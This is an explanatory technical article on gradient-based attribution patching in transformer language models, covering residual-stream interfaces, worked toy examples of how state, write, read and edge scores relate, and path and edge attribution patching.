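# Where to Measure: Interfaces in Gradient-Based Causal Attribution for Transformers

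## Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching is a basic experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a single internal vector with the value it took on another input, lets the rest of the model recompute, and measures how the output changes. This gives direct causal evidence about that vector, but it is slow because every vector needs its own run and a large language model can have billions of candidates. *Attribution patching* uses one gradient computation to estimate the effect of patching every vector. The accuracy of the estimate, and sometimes even the quantity being estimated, depends on which vector the researcher differentiates with respect to.

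### The residual stream

A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token. In between, the model carries one vector per position through a stack of $L$ layers. In GPT-2 the starting vector $r_0$ is the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Each layer then adds to the vector twice, once from an attention sublayer and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

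$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{N}(r_\ell)), \qquad r_\ell^{\mathrm{mid}} = r_\ell + a_\ell$$

$$m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{N}(r_\ell^{\mathrm{mid}})), \qquad r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell^{\mathrm{mid}} + m_\ell$$

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{N}(r_L)$$

$\mathrm{N}$ is a normalisation step. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. $\mathrm{N}$ comes before each sublayer and again before $W_U$, the matrix that maps the last vector to logits. The MLP processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and in these models it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones.

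No step in the equations overwrites the running vector. Substituting each line into the next gives

$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

a plain sum of everything that the sublayers have added. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe attention layers and MLPs as reading from it and writing to it, in a notation close to that of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The whole vector $r_\ell$ at one layer and position is a *state*. The vector that one component adds is its *write*, and the state as one component receives it is its *read*.

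Both kinds of write can be split further. An attention layer's write is the sum of its heads' writes, and GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The dot products of queries with keys give attention scores, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the values is multiplied by an output matrix and added to the stream. An MLP's write is a sum over neurons, plus a constant. Each neuron applies a nonlinear activation function to a weighted sum of the normalised state, then adds its fixed output vector multiplied by the result.

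### A patch, step by step

The standard test case is indirect-object identification. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In a test of GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues, who ran the test, traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads, so later work often uses the task to check a method against a known answer.

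In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which the second "John" becomes "Mary", which changes the correct continuation from "Mary" to "John". The *metric* is a single number that summarises the output, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To test whether an internal vector carries the information that separates the two prompts, the researcher first runs the clean prompt and saves its activations. This is the *source run*. In the *base run*, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces the chosen vector with its saved value, and recomputes everything downstream.

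Write $M(a)$ for the metric on the base run when the chosen vector has the value $a$, and let $a_b$ and $a_s$ be its values on the base and source runs. The *exact effect* of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a_s) - M(a_b).$$

Nanda applies such a patch to the states of GPT-2 small at every layer and position. The set-up alone determines two of the results. Before the first layer, the patch must work at the second subject and nowhere else, because the prompts differ only there. It must also work at the final position after the last layer, since the model computes its answer from that position. The experiment's finding is that the effect stays at the second subject until about layers 7 and 8, then jumps to the final token without passing through any token in between. Positions before the second subject show exactly zero effect throughout because the prompts are identical up to that point.

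Everything the prompts share also drops out of the result. Both are in English and both call for a name, so a component that recognises either fact behaves the same way in the two runs. Patching therefore traces only the difference between the prompts, not the rest of the task. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several corruptions of the same sentence that each isolate something different. Replacing only the names traces where the model represents their values, while swapping their order traces the value of the indirect object but not its position.

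Two other tasks recur in the literature. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the Greater-Than task, in which the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a two-digit number above 32. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) made factual recall a standard subject for patching. In this task, the model has to complete a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

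The choice of metric matters nearly as much as the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is close to linear in the final state. Probabilities are exponential in the logits, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may move the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead. In the name task, it runs from $-x$ on the corrupted prompt to $+x$ on the clean one. Nanda points out that a patch that merely zeroed all the logits would bring the difference to zero, and so would count as recovering half the gap.

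### The first-order estimate

Treat $M$ as an ordinary function of the vector $a$, with the base run supplying every other value that the downstream computation needs. Let $\delta = a_s - a_b$. A Taylor expansion around the base value gives

$$M(a_b + \delta) = M(a_b) + \nabla M(a_b)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $a_b$. Moving $M(a_b)$ to the left turns that side into the exact effect. Keeping only the linear term on the right gives the *attribution score*:

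$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a_b)\cdot(a_s - a_b).$$

In code, $\hat\Delta$ is an elementwise product followed by a sum. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error $\Delta - \hat\Delta$ as the quadratic term plus a remainder, so the score is exact whenever $M$ is linear along the line from $a_b$ to $a_s$. Nanda counts five sources of nonlinearity in a transformer: the attention softmax, the neurons' activation functions, the multiplication of values by attention weights, the normalisation, and the final softmax if the metric includes it.

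Attribution patching is fast because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm used to train these models. To find the derivative of one number with respect to the weights, backpropagation works backwards from the output and computes the derivative with respect to every intermediate vector. Training code normally discards these intermediate derivatives, but attribution patching keeps them, so one backward pass from the metric gives $\nabla M$ for every state, head and neuron at every position.

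Because the gradient estimate is linear, the score of a sum of vectors is the sum of their scores. Exact effects lack this property. An attention layer's score is therefore exactly the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each token position. Nanda warns that the sum is only meaningful for parts that act in parallel. A head in layer 7 can change what a head in layer 8 computes, so adding their two scores does not give the score of patching both.

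Results from a single pair of prompts are noisy, so researchers usually average over many. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average exact effect, but estimates it by averaging the absolute values of the scores. If a component raises the metric by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its contribution is 0, but the estimate would be 1 even if every score matched the exact effect. The paper averages absolute values to keep scores of opposite sign from cancelling and hiding a component that matters.

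### What the shortcut saves

Exact patching requires one forward pass per patch. Attribution patching requires two forward passes, to record the source and base activations, and one backward pass, no matter how many vectors the researcher scores. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes roughly as much as four forward passes.

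His example is GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. Each head is 64 wide, so there are 25 heads per layer and 1,200 in all. On a 100-token prompt, patching each head at each position takes $1{,}200 \times 100 = 120{,}000$ forward passes. Dividing by four gives a saving of about 30,000-fold. The ratio grows with the size of the model and with how finely it is divided for patching. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, counting a neuron once for each position.

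The comparison slightly overstates the gradient's advantage, as Nanda concedes. One can start by patching each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then patch positions separately only for the heads that turn out to matter. Compared with that more sensible search, the gradient's saving in the first round is about 300-fold.

Most users treat the scores as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the size of the score, then run exact patches on those at the top of the list. An overestimate does little harm because the exact patch exposes it. An underestimate is worse because a component with a wrongly small score never gets checked. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, still start from the plain attribution score on models of the Qwen3 and Gemma-2 families, and use a limited number of exact patches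 to correct it.

### Patching in two directions

In the example above, the source was clean and the base corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *denoising*, and it tests whether the patched vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In *noising*, the source is corrupted and the base clean, which tests whether the vector's clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Nanda's post mainly uses denoising, while Kramár and colleagues use the clean run as the base.

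The two directions are easy to mistake for mirror images. Heimersheim and Nanda separate them with a toy network in which components A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output:

| Circuit | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C only | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C only |

With an AND gate, restoring A on a corrupted run doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A on a clean run breaks the output. With an OR gate, restoring either input on a corrupted run restores the output, but corrupting only one on a clean run leaves the output intact. Real models contain something like both. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name when researchers disable the heads that normally do it, which is roughly an OR gate.

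A second hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows that a component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour without being the whole mechanism. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which detects the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effects of the earlier components.

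In the AND and OR gates, the gradient estimate misses no effect that activation patching detects. Let A and B take the values 0 and 1, and write AND as $AB$ and OR as $A + B - AB$. The derivative of $AB$ with respect to $A$ is $B$, which is 0 on the corrupted run and 1 on the clean one. For the OR gate the derivative is $1 - B$, which is 1 on the corrupted run and 0 on the clean one. Multiplying each derivative by the change in $A$ gives the exact effect of patching $A$ in all four cases. Any effects missed here are missed because the researcher patches one input at a time. Nanda argues more generally that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. However, the estimate is exact for the gates because each formula is linear in each input taken separately, and Kramár and colleagues later documented misses caused by the gradient alone.

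Switching the patching direction changes more than the sign of the score. It reverses the difference $\delta$, but it also takes the gradient from a different run, with different values throughout the rest of the model.

### Where the replacement happens

Nanda developed the method at Anthropic in February and March 2022, in a project he describes as incomplete. He credits much of it to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, then the company's interpretability team. He finished the write-up in his own time and published it as a blog post in 2023. Kramár and colleagues trace similar formulas to work on network pruning from 2016 onwards, where engineers used them to find units they could delete. Nanda's contribution was to treat the product of gradient and difference as an estimate of the result of a particular experiment, activation patching between two matched prompts,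 so that the estimate could be checked against the experiment.

He also checked it against that experiment, on the name task in GPT-2 small. The scores matched the exact effects well for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of whole layers except the first MLP. They matched poorly for that MLP and for residual stream states. He attributed this to replacing an entire state, which is a large change, while a linear estimate suits small ones, and said normalisation makes the problem worse. The evidence was one notebook on one small model, and the post presents the comparison mostly as scatter plots. Still, the comparison showed early on that the same formula, on the same prompts, can be reliable at one point in the network and useless at another.

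An *interface* is the tensor, layer, and token position at which a researcher replaces an activation or takes a gradient with respect to it. Papers also call it a hook point, a site, a node, or the granularity of a patch.

| Interface | What the source value replaces |
|---|---|
| State | The whole residual-stream vector at one layer and position |
| Write | The vector that one attention layer, head or MLP adds to the stream |
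| Read | The state as one component receives it, treated as a private copy that no other component sees |
| Edge | The part of one component's write that reaches one particular later read |
| Query, key or value | One of the three vectors that a head computes at a position |
| Attention score or weight | The number linking two positions in a head, before or after the softmax |
| Head output | The weighted sum of values, before the output matrix |
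| Neuron | One number inside an MLP, before or after the activation function |
| Feature or subspace | An activation's coordinate in a learned dictionary, or its component along chosen directions |

Moving from one row to another may change the causal question, or it may change only the error in the gradient estimate. Replacing a state instead of a read changes the question, because a state affects what every later component receives, while a read affects only one component. Kramár and colleagues give an example where only the error changes. The exact effect of patching a neuron is the same before and after its activation function, but they use the value after it because the metric is closer to linear in that value, which makes the gradient estimate more accurate. Such pairs are *equivalent interfaces*, and any disagreement between their scores can only come from the estimate.

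## What is claimed by a score on a state, a write or a read

States, writes and reads are vectors of the same width at the same token positions, and the code for patching them is nearly identical. The patches differ in how much of the base run they leave unchanged.

### What each patch leaves alone

Patching a state replaces the embedding and every earlier component's addition at that position with their source values, all at once, and all later components then work from the new vector. The score estimates how the output would change if the model had reached this layer and position with the source prompt's accumulated vector, regardless of which components wrote the relevant part of it. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) defines the operation with an explicit token mask. Positions inside the mask receive the source run's states, positions outside it keep their base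 states, and the model computes all later layers from the mixture. The mask is part of the interface, so patching an instruction's keywords and patching the last token are different experiments, even at the same layer.

A write patch leaves the earlier stream unchanged. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) define their unit as the vector that one attention layer or MLP writes at the token where the model predicts the answer. In GPT-2 small, they patched the first MLP's write from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" into a run on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from rank 1 to rank 95.

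Later components respond to a patched write, so its score includes the effects of their responses. Guo and colleagues measured this contribution over 500 prompt pairs by repeating the swap in the early layer while holding the late attention and MLP writes at that position to their original values. This removed 82% of the swap's effect on the output, measured by mean squared change. Most of the early write's effect therefore came from later layers' responses to it rather than from the vector reaching the output unaltered.

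Nanda pictures a read's private copy as a clone of the residual stream made just before the component. Patching the clone tests what would happen if only this component had received the other prompt's accumulated vector. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a still narrower patch, which replaces the keys and values that a layer derives from one input token, but only for queries at the positions that produce the output. Other queries still use the original keys and values, and the token's own stream does not change.

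In practice, reads are scored less often than states or writes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists residual-stream states, MLP outputs and head outputs as the main objects of causal patching. The first are states and the other two are writes, so a high score doesn't mean the same thing for everything on the list.

### One gradient, two scores

Write $r'$ for the state just after a component, $r$ for the state just before it and $w$ for the component's write, so that

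$$r' = r + w.$$

In a write patch $r$ stays fixed, and adding a small vector to $w$ adds the same vector to $r'$. The derivative of $r'$ with respect to $w$ is the identity matrix. The gradient of the metric at the write therefore equals its gradient at the state just after, and both can go by one name, $g$. The two scores are

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{write}} = g\cdot\delta w, \qquad \hat\Delta_{\text{state}} = g\cdot\delta r' = g\cdot\delta r + g\cdot\delta w.$$

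The two scores differ by $g\cdot\delta r$, the part already in the stream when the component received it. The score of the state $r$ is different from this term because it uses that state's own gradient, which also includes the routes through the component.

The location of a hook in the code does not determine which interface the researcher has patched. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers. It patches the state between attention and MLP "through the attention output", which works because anything added to the attention output arrives unchanged in the state after it. The hook is on a write, but the replacement value makes this a state patch.

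A description of a method can be ambiguous in the same way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies attribution patching to two robot-control models. It describes the site as the residual stream immediately after the attention output projection, and the purpose as isolating the contribution of each layer's attention output. Isolating that contribution requires multiplying the gradient by the difference in the write. Multiplying the same gradient by the difference in the state would also score everything that earlier layers had added.

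### How the scores add up

Edge scores link write scores to read scores exactly. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) treats the embedding, attention layers and MLP layers as nodes, and draws an edge from each node's output to the input of every later node.

Fix one token position. Let $w_i$ be the write of component $i$, counting the embedding as component 0, and let $q_j$ be the private copy that component $j$ reads, counting the output step as the last reader. Each read is the sum of the writes before it:

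$$q_j = \sum_{i<j} w_i.$$

Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to $q_j$, which covers component $j$ and everything that follows from its output. Nanda defines the score of an edge as this gradient times the change in the earlier write:

$$e_{ij} = g_j \cdot \delta w_i.$$

A write can affect the output only by entering later reads, and it enters each of them with derivative one. By the chain rule its gradient is the sum of theirs, and multiplying by $\delta w_i$ gives

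$$\hat\Delta(w_i) = \sum_{j>i} g_j\cdot\delta w_i = \sum_{j>i} e_{ij}.$$

A write's score is the sum of the scores of the edges leaving it. For a read, the gradient is a single vector and the difference is a sum:

$$\hat\Delta(q_j) = g_j\cdot\delta q_j = \sum_{i<j} g_j\cdot\delta w_i = \sum_{i<j} e_{ij}.$$

A read's score is the sum of the scores of the edges arriving at it, a rule that Nanda also states.

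The difference at a state is the sum of the earlier writes' differences, and its gradient is the sum of the later reads' gradients. So a state's score is the sum of the scores of all edges that pass through it, from any earlier write to any later read at that position.

These rules, like the sum over an attention layer's heads, hold for scores in any transformer but generally not for exact effects. Edges in this scheme never cross token positions, because information moves between tokens inside an attention layer, from its read at one token to its write at another.

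### A worked example

Take a model with one token position, two layers and a stream that is a single number. The embedding writes $r_0 = x$. Layer 1 writes $2r_0$, layer 2 writes $-0.5\,r_1$, and the metric is the final state $r_2$. Then

$$r_1 = r_0 + 2r_0 = 3x, \qquad r_2 = r_1 - 0.5\,r_1 = 1.5x.$$

The base run has $x=0$ and the source run has $x=1$, so the metric rises from 0 to 1.5. Working backwards from $r_2$ gives the gradients, and each score is the gradient times the change.

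| Interface | Gradient | Change from base to source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State $r_0$ | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| State $r_1$ | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| State $r_2$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Embedding's write | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Layer 1's write | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2's write | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Layer 1's read | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2's read | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Output's read | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every step is linear, so each score equals the exact effect of its patch. The scores differ only because the patches are different experiments. The state $r_1$ and layer 1's write both have gradient 0.5, but the state changes by 3 and the write by 2.

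The edge table has one row per write and one column per read:

| | Layer 1's read | Layer 2's read | Output's read | Write score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | **1.5** |
| Layer 1 | | −1 | 2 | **1** |
| Layer 2 | | | −1.5 | **−1.5** |
| **Read score** | **1** | **−1.5** | **1.5** | |

Each row adds up to a write score and each column to a read score. Four edges pass the state $r_1$. The embedding's edges to layer 2 and to the output have scores of −0.5 and 1, and layer 1's edges to layer 2 and to the output have scores of −1 and 2. These four scores sum to 1.5, which is the score of $r_1$. The embedding's edge to the output passes all three states, so adding the three state scores together would count that edge's score three times.

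The write scores sum to 1, although the metric rises by 1.5. To see why, follow each complete route from the embedding to the output. The direct route contributes 1, the route through layer 1 contributes 2, the route through layer 2 contributes −0.5, and the route through both contributes −1. These sum to 1.5. But a write's score includes every route that passes through that write, so the sum of write scores counts a route once for each write on it. The direct route counts once, the routes through a single layer count twice, and the route through both counts three times:

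$$1\times 1 + 2\times 2 + 2\times(-0.5) + 3\times(-1) = 1.$$

There is no general correction for this. If layer 2 wrote $+0.5\,r_1$ instead, the metric would rise by 4.5 and the write scores would sum to 9.

### Adding writes from different layers

In the toy model, adding up scores to predict the effect of patching a group can even give the wrong sign, although the model has no nonlinearity. Layer 1's write scores 1 and layer 2's scores −1.5, for a sum of −0.5. Patching both sets the writes to 2 and −1.5 while the embedding stays at 0, so the metric rises to 0.5. The sum is wrong because layer 1's score includes −1 for its effect through layer 2, and the joint patch blocks that route by overwriting layer 2's write.

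Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, build a procedure around this problem. They give Pythia-410M (24 layers of 16 heads) long strings of the letters B, C and A that differ in how many Bs and Cs they contain. The metric is the difference between the logits of two unrelated answer words. Their unit is one head's write at the final prompt position, after its output matrix. They first rank heads by the dot product of that write with the direction separating the two answer words, which is close to the score of the head's edge to the output. They explicitly don't assume that these dot products sum to the effect of an intervention, and they call a small gap between the sum and the effect "an additional condition, not a consequence of residual-stream additivity".

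"Where to Measure" uses the ranking only to draw up a shortlist, then tests sets of heads by changing all of the selected writes in one forward pass. In one arrangement of the letters, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the effect of the counts. In another, zeroing all 12 heads allowed removed 66%. A rerun at higher numerical precision found cases where adding a head to the set lowered the set's combined score, which a ranking of single heads can't show.

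Totals also depend on how many components a researcher divides the model into. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped the output of each attention head and each MLP between requests that called for different software tools. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest head and the strongest MLP have similar effects, 0.44 and 0.41. Summing the effects makes attention seem over seven times as important, with a total of 25.8 for the 1,152 heads and 3.4 for the 36 MLPs. Wu and colleagues compare the strongest components because an architecture with more heads would have a higher total.

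Even a single write's score depends on the stream around it. Hindupur and colleagues report that restoring one head's clean write has almost no effect when the surrounding stream is still corrupted. To find the heads that matter, they therefore restore part or all of the incoming state at the same position along with each head, and show the effect of restoring the state alone as a baseline. This measures the effect of the head's write given a partly or fully restored stream, which differs from the ordinary write score.

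### When two interfaces ask the same question

In the toy model, each layer's read and write have the same score. Compare a vector $a$ with a later vector $b$. Patching either one has the same exact effect if two conditions hold:

1. $a$ influences the metric only through $b$.
2. Putting the source value of $a$ into the base run is enough to give $b$ its source value.

The two interfaces are then equivalent. Layer 1's write and the state $r_1$ meet the first condition but not the second, because patching the write leaves the embedding's contribution at its base value.

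| Pair | Equivalent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A write and the state just after it | No | The earlier stream keeps its base value in the write patch |
| An MLP's read and write at one position | Yes | The read alone determines the write |
| The states before and after an MLP at one position | Yes | The MLP uses no other position |
| An attention layer's read and write at one position | No | The write also depends on reads at other positions |
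| An attention layer's reads and writes at all positions | Yes | The reads together determine all the writes |
| The states of two layers at all positions | Yes | Each set of states determines everything after it |

A second toy model shows how much the scores of equivalent interfaces can differ. The stream is again one number, $r$, which is −1 on the base run and 1 on the source run. An MLP writes $\max(0, r)$, and the metric is the state after the MLP. On the base run, the MLP's write and its slope are both 0.

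| Interface | Exact effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| State before the MLP | 3 | 2 |
| State after the MLP | 3 | 3 |
| MLP's read | 1 | 0 |
| MLP's write | 1 | 1 |

The score at the read uses the MLP's slope at the base value, so it doesn't account for the MLP switching on at zero. The score at the write uses the MLP's actual change, which the researcher has already recorded in the two forward passes. In general, moving to a later equivalent interface replaces a linear approximation of the computation in between with a measurement, but everything further downstream is still approximated linearly. This usually reduces the total error, though two errors of opposite sign can cancel at the earlier interface and not at the later one.

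In the example, moving from the MLP's write to the state after it changes the exact effect from 1 to 3, so the score there estimates a different quantity. Moving from the MLP's write to its read leaves the exact effect at 1 but changes the score from 1 to 0, which is a worse estimate of the same quantity. A researcher who sees two scores disagree can't tell from the numbers alone which has happened, but can usually work it out from the two conditions above.

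Hindupur and colleagues note that patching the full state before the MLP gives the same result as patching the full state at the end of the layer. This equivalence depends on patching the whole vector. They also patch only along chosen directions, where the two sites differ. Along the direction that encodes the first number, the average for each number accounts for 87% of the variance before the MLP but only 35% at the end of the layer, so they ran a sweep over number values at the earlier site.

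The last row of the equivalence table provides a check on the gradient that needs no extra runs. Replacing the states at every position in a layer makes the base run identical to the source run from that layer on, so the exact effect is the full difference between the two runs' metrics. The attribution scores for individual positions should sum to that difference at every layer, and any discrepancy is estimation error. A correct sum is weaker evidence, because errors at different positions can cancel.

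The same fact limits what we can learn from such a patch. Later layers have nothing else to compute from, so replacing the full residual-stream representation restores the clean prediction even if a single head did all the relevant computation. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. It reports that this replacement recovered about 100% of the clean prediction at every layer, and calls the result consistent with a highly distributed representation, but a computation confined to one head could produce the same result. The paper's patches to single blocks of the table are more informative. For the block holding the label, recovery is near zero in early layers and reaches about 100% at layer 17.

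### Locating information and locating computation

State scores in the toy model stay at 1.5 even though layer 1 triples the stream and layer 2 halves it, so flat state scores don't show that the layers in between are idle. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) concludes from state patching that, in its unmodified model, most of the relevant computation is over by layer 8 and later layers merely preserve the information. State patching supports only the narrower claim that the patched positions hold enough information by layer 8 to recover the answer. A researcher has to patch the later layers' writes to find out whether those layers still act on that information.

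The study then patches the input to attention, the attention output and the MLP output of each layer separately. "The input to attention" could mean the read, which is a copy that only attention uses, or the state, which the rest of the network also uses. For layer 1 of the toy model, the read scores 1 and the state scores 1.5.

Nanda makes a similar point about the name task, where the effect of state patches jumps from the second subject to the final token around layers 7 and 8. In GPT-2 small, some heads detect at the second subject that the name is a repeat, and other heads then move the result to the final token. But a different model could move the name itself to the final token and detect the repetition there. Both designs would produce the same map of state effects, because both keep the distinguishing information at the second subject until those layers.

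The problem appears again in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model answers questions about weekdays, months and hours. For weekdays, patching whole states locates the model's eventual answer at the last token at layer 18. The paper then examines whether the model computed the answer there or copied it from elsewhere. Patching the starting day works only at that day's own token and stops working after layers 15 to 17, which suggests that attention then moves information about the day to the last token.

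Write scores narrow the search because each write belongs to one component, but they don't show whether that component did the computation. A component's source write comes from a run in which the component received source inputs, so the change in its write includes what earlier components computed. A head that copies a finished answer to the final token can have the same write score as a head that computes the answer there. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related problem with two circuits. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching whole components can't distinguish these circuits, but patching the edge from A to the output can, because that edge carries an effect only in the second circuit.

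Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, argue that a module can look critical because it gathers or amplifies upstream signals, even if its own weights don't implement the ability in question. Their method keeps the input fixed and copies one component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into the untuned version of that model. They then check whether a known internal direction for instruction-following recovers. In their results, early components are the likely source of the ability, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route the signal, and later components turn it into output. The method needs two versions of a model that differ in the ability, so it can only find the source of what training changed between them.

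### One position among many

A state patch at one position can also have no effect when the information is elsewhere in the same layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" in the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana patched states from a run without the prohibition into a run with it, at the position where the model chooses the first word of its answer, and measured the change in the probability of the forbidden word. The test used 250 prompts, half of which the model had answered without using the word.

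In layers 0 to 17, the patch changed the probability by less than 0.01. Rana explains that later layers could still read the instruction from other positions, so attention would bring the prohibition back after the patch had removed it. The near-zero result is correct for the state at one position, but it doesn't show how much the early layers process the instruction itself.

On the prompts where the model had obeyed, the effect rose to +0.24 at layer 26 and +0.38 at layer 27. The set-up guarantees the layer 27 figure, as it did for the final token in the name task, because the patch reproduces the other run's answer. The 0.38 is therefore the average amount by which the instruction had lowered the probability. The effect first appears around layer 18, which is the informative result. Patching only a layer's attention output at the same position never changed the probability by more than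 0.10. Rana concludes that no single layer's attention output carries the effect there, which is compatible with several layers each writing part of it.

A wider mask can show where the missing information is. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* uses prompts that differ only in the instruction, and patches three kinds of position: the instruction's keywords, the last token before the answer, and content tokens shared by both prompts. The content tokens serve as a control because their embeddings are identical. If patching their states changes the answer, attention must already have carried information about the instruction to them.

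## Edges, stopped gradients and effects that cancel

A write's score combines every route from that write to the output. Two attention heads can have the same score even if one affects the answer directly and the other only changes what a later head does. To tell them apart, a researcher has to patch some routes and leave others alone.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* in their study of the name task. They changed what one attention head sent to the query, key or value input of a later head, and kept the rest of the first head's influence as it was. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. When several components use the same value, the extended method copies the computation that produced it, so that each component has its own version. Repeating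 this back to the input gives each route its own copy of the input. The researcher can then feed the source prompt to some copies and the base prompt to the others.

In the two-layer toy model from the previous section, layer 1 writes $2r_0$ and layer 2 writes $-0.5\,r_1$. It has four routes, so the input $x$ becomes four copies:

$$r_2 = x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5\,(x_3 + 2x_4).$$

Here $x_1$ goes straight to the output, $x_2$ passes through layer 1, $x_3$ through layer 2 and $x_4$ through both. Setting $x_4$ to 1 and the others to 0 changes the metric by −1, which is the effect of the route through both layers. Patching layer 1's write can't isolate that route, because it also changes the route through layer 1 alone. Researchers in causal inference call the effect of a chosen set of routes a *path-specific effect*, following work by Judea Pearl.

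Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a standard account of *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". According to this account, an early head at "athan" records that the previous token was "N". At the second "N", a later *induction head* attends to a position with that record and copies the token there.

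The test used a two-layer attention-only model and 100,000 web texts. Feeding unrelated text to every route through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and this change was defined as 0% explained. The researchers then kept the correct text only on the routes that the account requires. The account explained 64% of the behaviour when only the heads' value input was restricted, 49% when only the query input was, 53% when only the key input was, and 28% when all three were. The account therefore leaves out much of what these heads use, and patching whole heads would not have revealed this.

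The number of routes grows too fast with depth to test each one. A signal can pass through or around each of GPT-2 small's 24 sublayers, so a single token position has $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, routes before counting individual heads.

### Edge attribution patching

An edge covers every route that goes straight from one write to one later read, however it continues from there. If only whole sublayers, the embedding and the output count as endpoints, GPT-2 small has 325 edges at one position.

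Kramár and colleagues define the exact effect of an edge in two steps. First they patch the sender, hold all components between sender and receiver at their base values, and record the receiver's output. Then they restore the sender, set the receiver's output to the recorded value, and recompute the rest of the model. The resulting effect is direct up to the receiver and total beyond it. In the toy model, the embedding's edge to layer 1 has an effect of 1, because layer 1's response adds 2 directly and subtracts 1 through layer 2.

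The gradient estimate of this effect is the score from the previous section, $e_{ij} = g_j\cdot\delta w_i$, the change in the sender's write times the gradient at the receiver's read. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) turned the score into a search procedure called *edge attribution patching* (EAP). EAP scores every edge and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. These edges form a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is supposed to account for the behaviour.

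The gradient $g_j$ has to belong to the receiver's private copy of the stream, not to the state that all later components share. One way to get the private gradient is to insert a copying operation just before the component's normalisation step and save the gradient there. For a whole sublayer, subtraction also works. If $r$ is the state before the sublayer and $r'$ the state after it, a change in $r$ reaches the output either by staying in the stream or by passing through the sublayer, so

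$$\nabla_r M = \nabla_{r'} M + g_j, \qquad g_j = \nabla_r M - \nabla_{r'} M.$$

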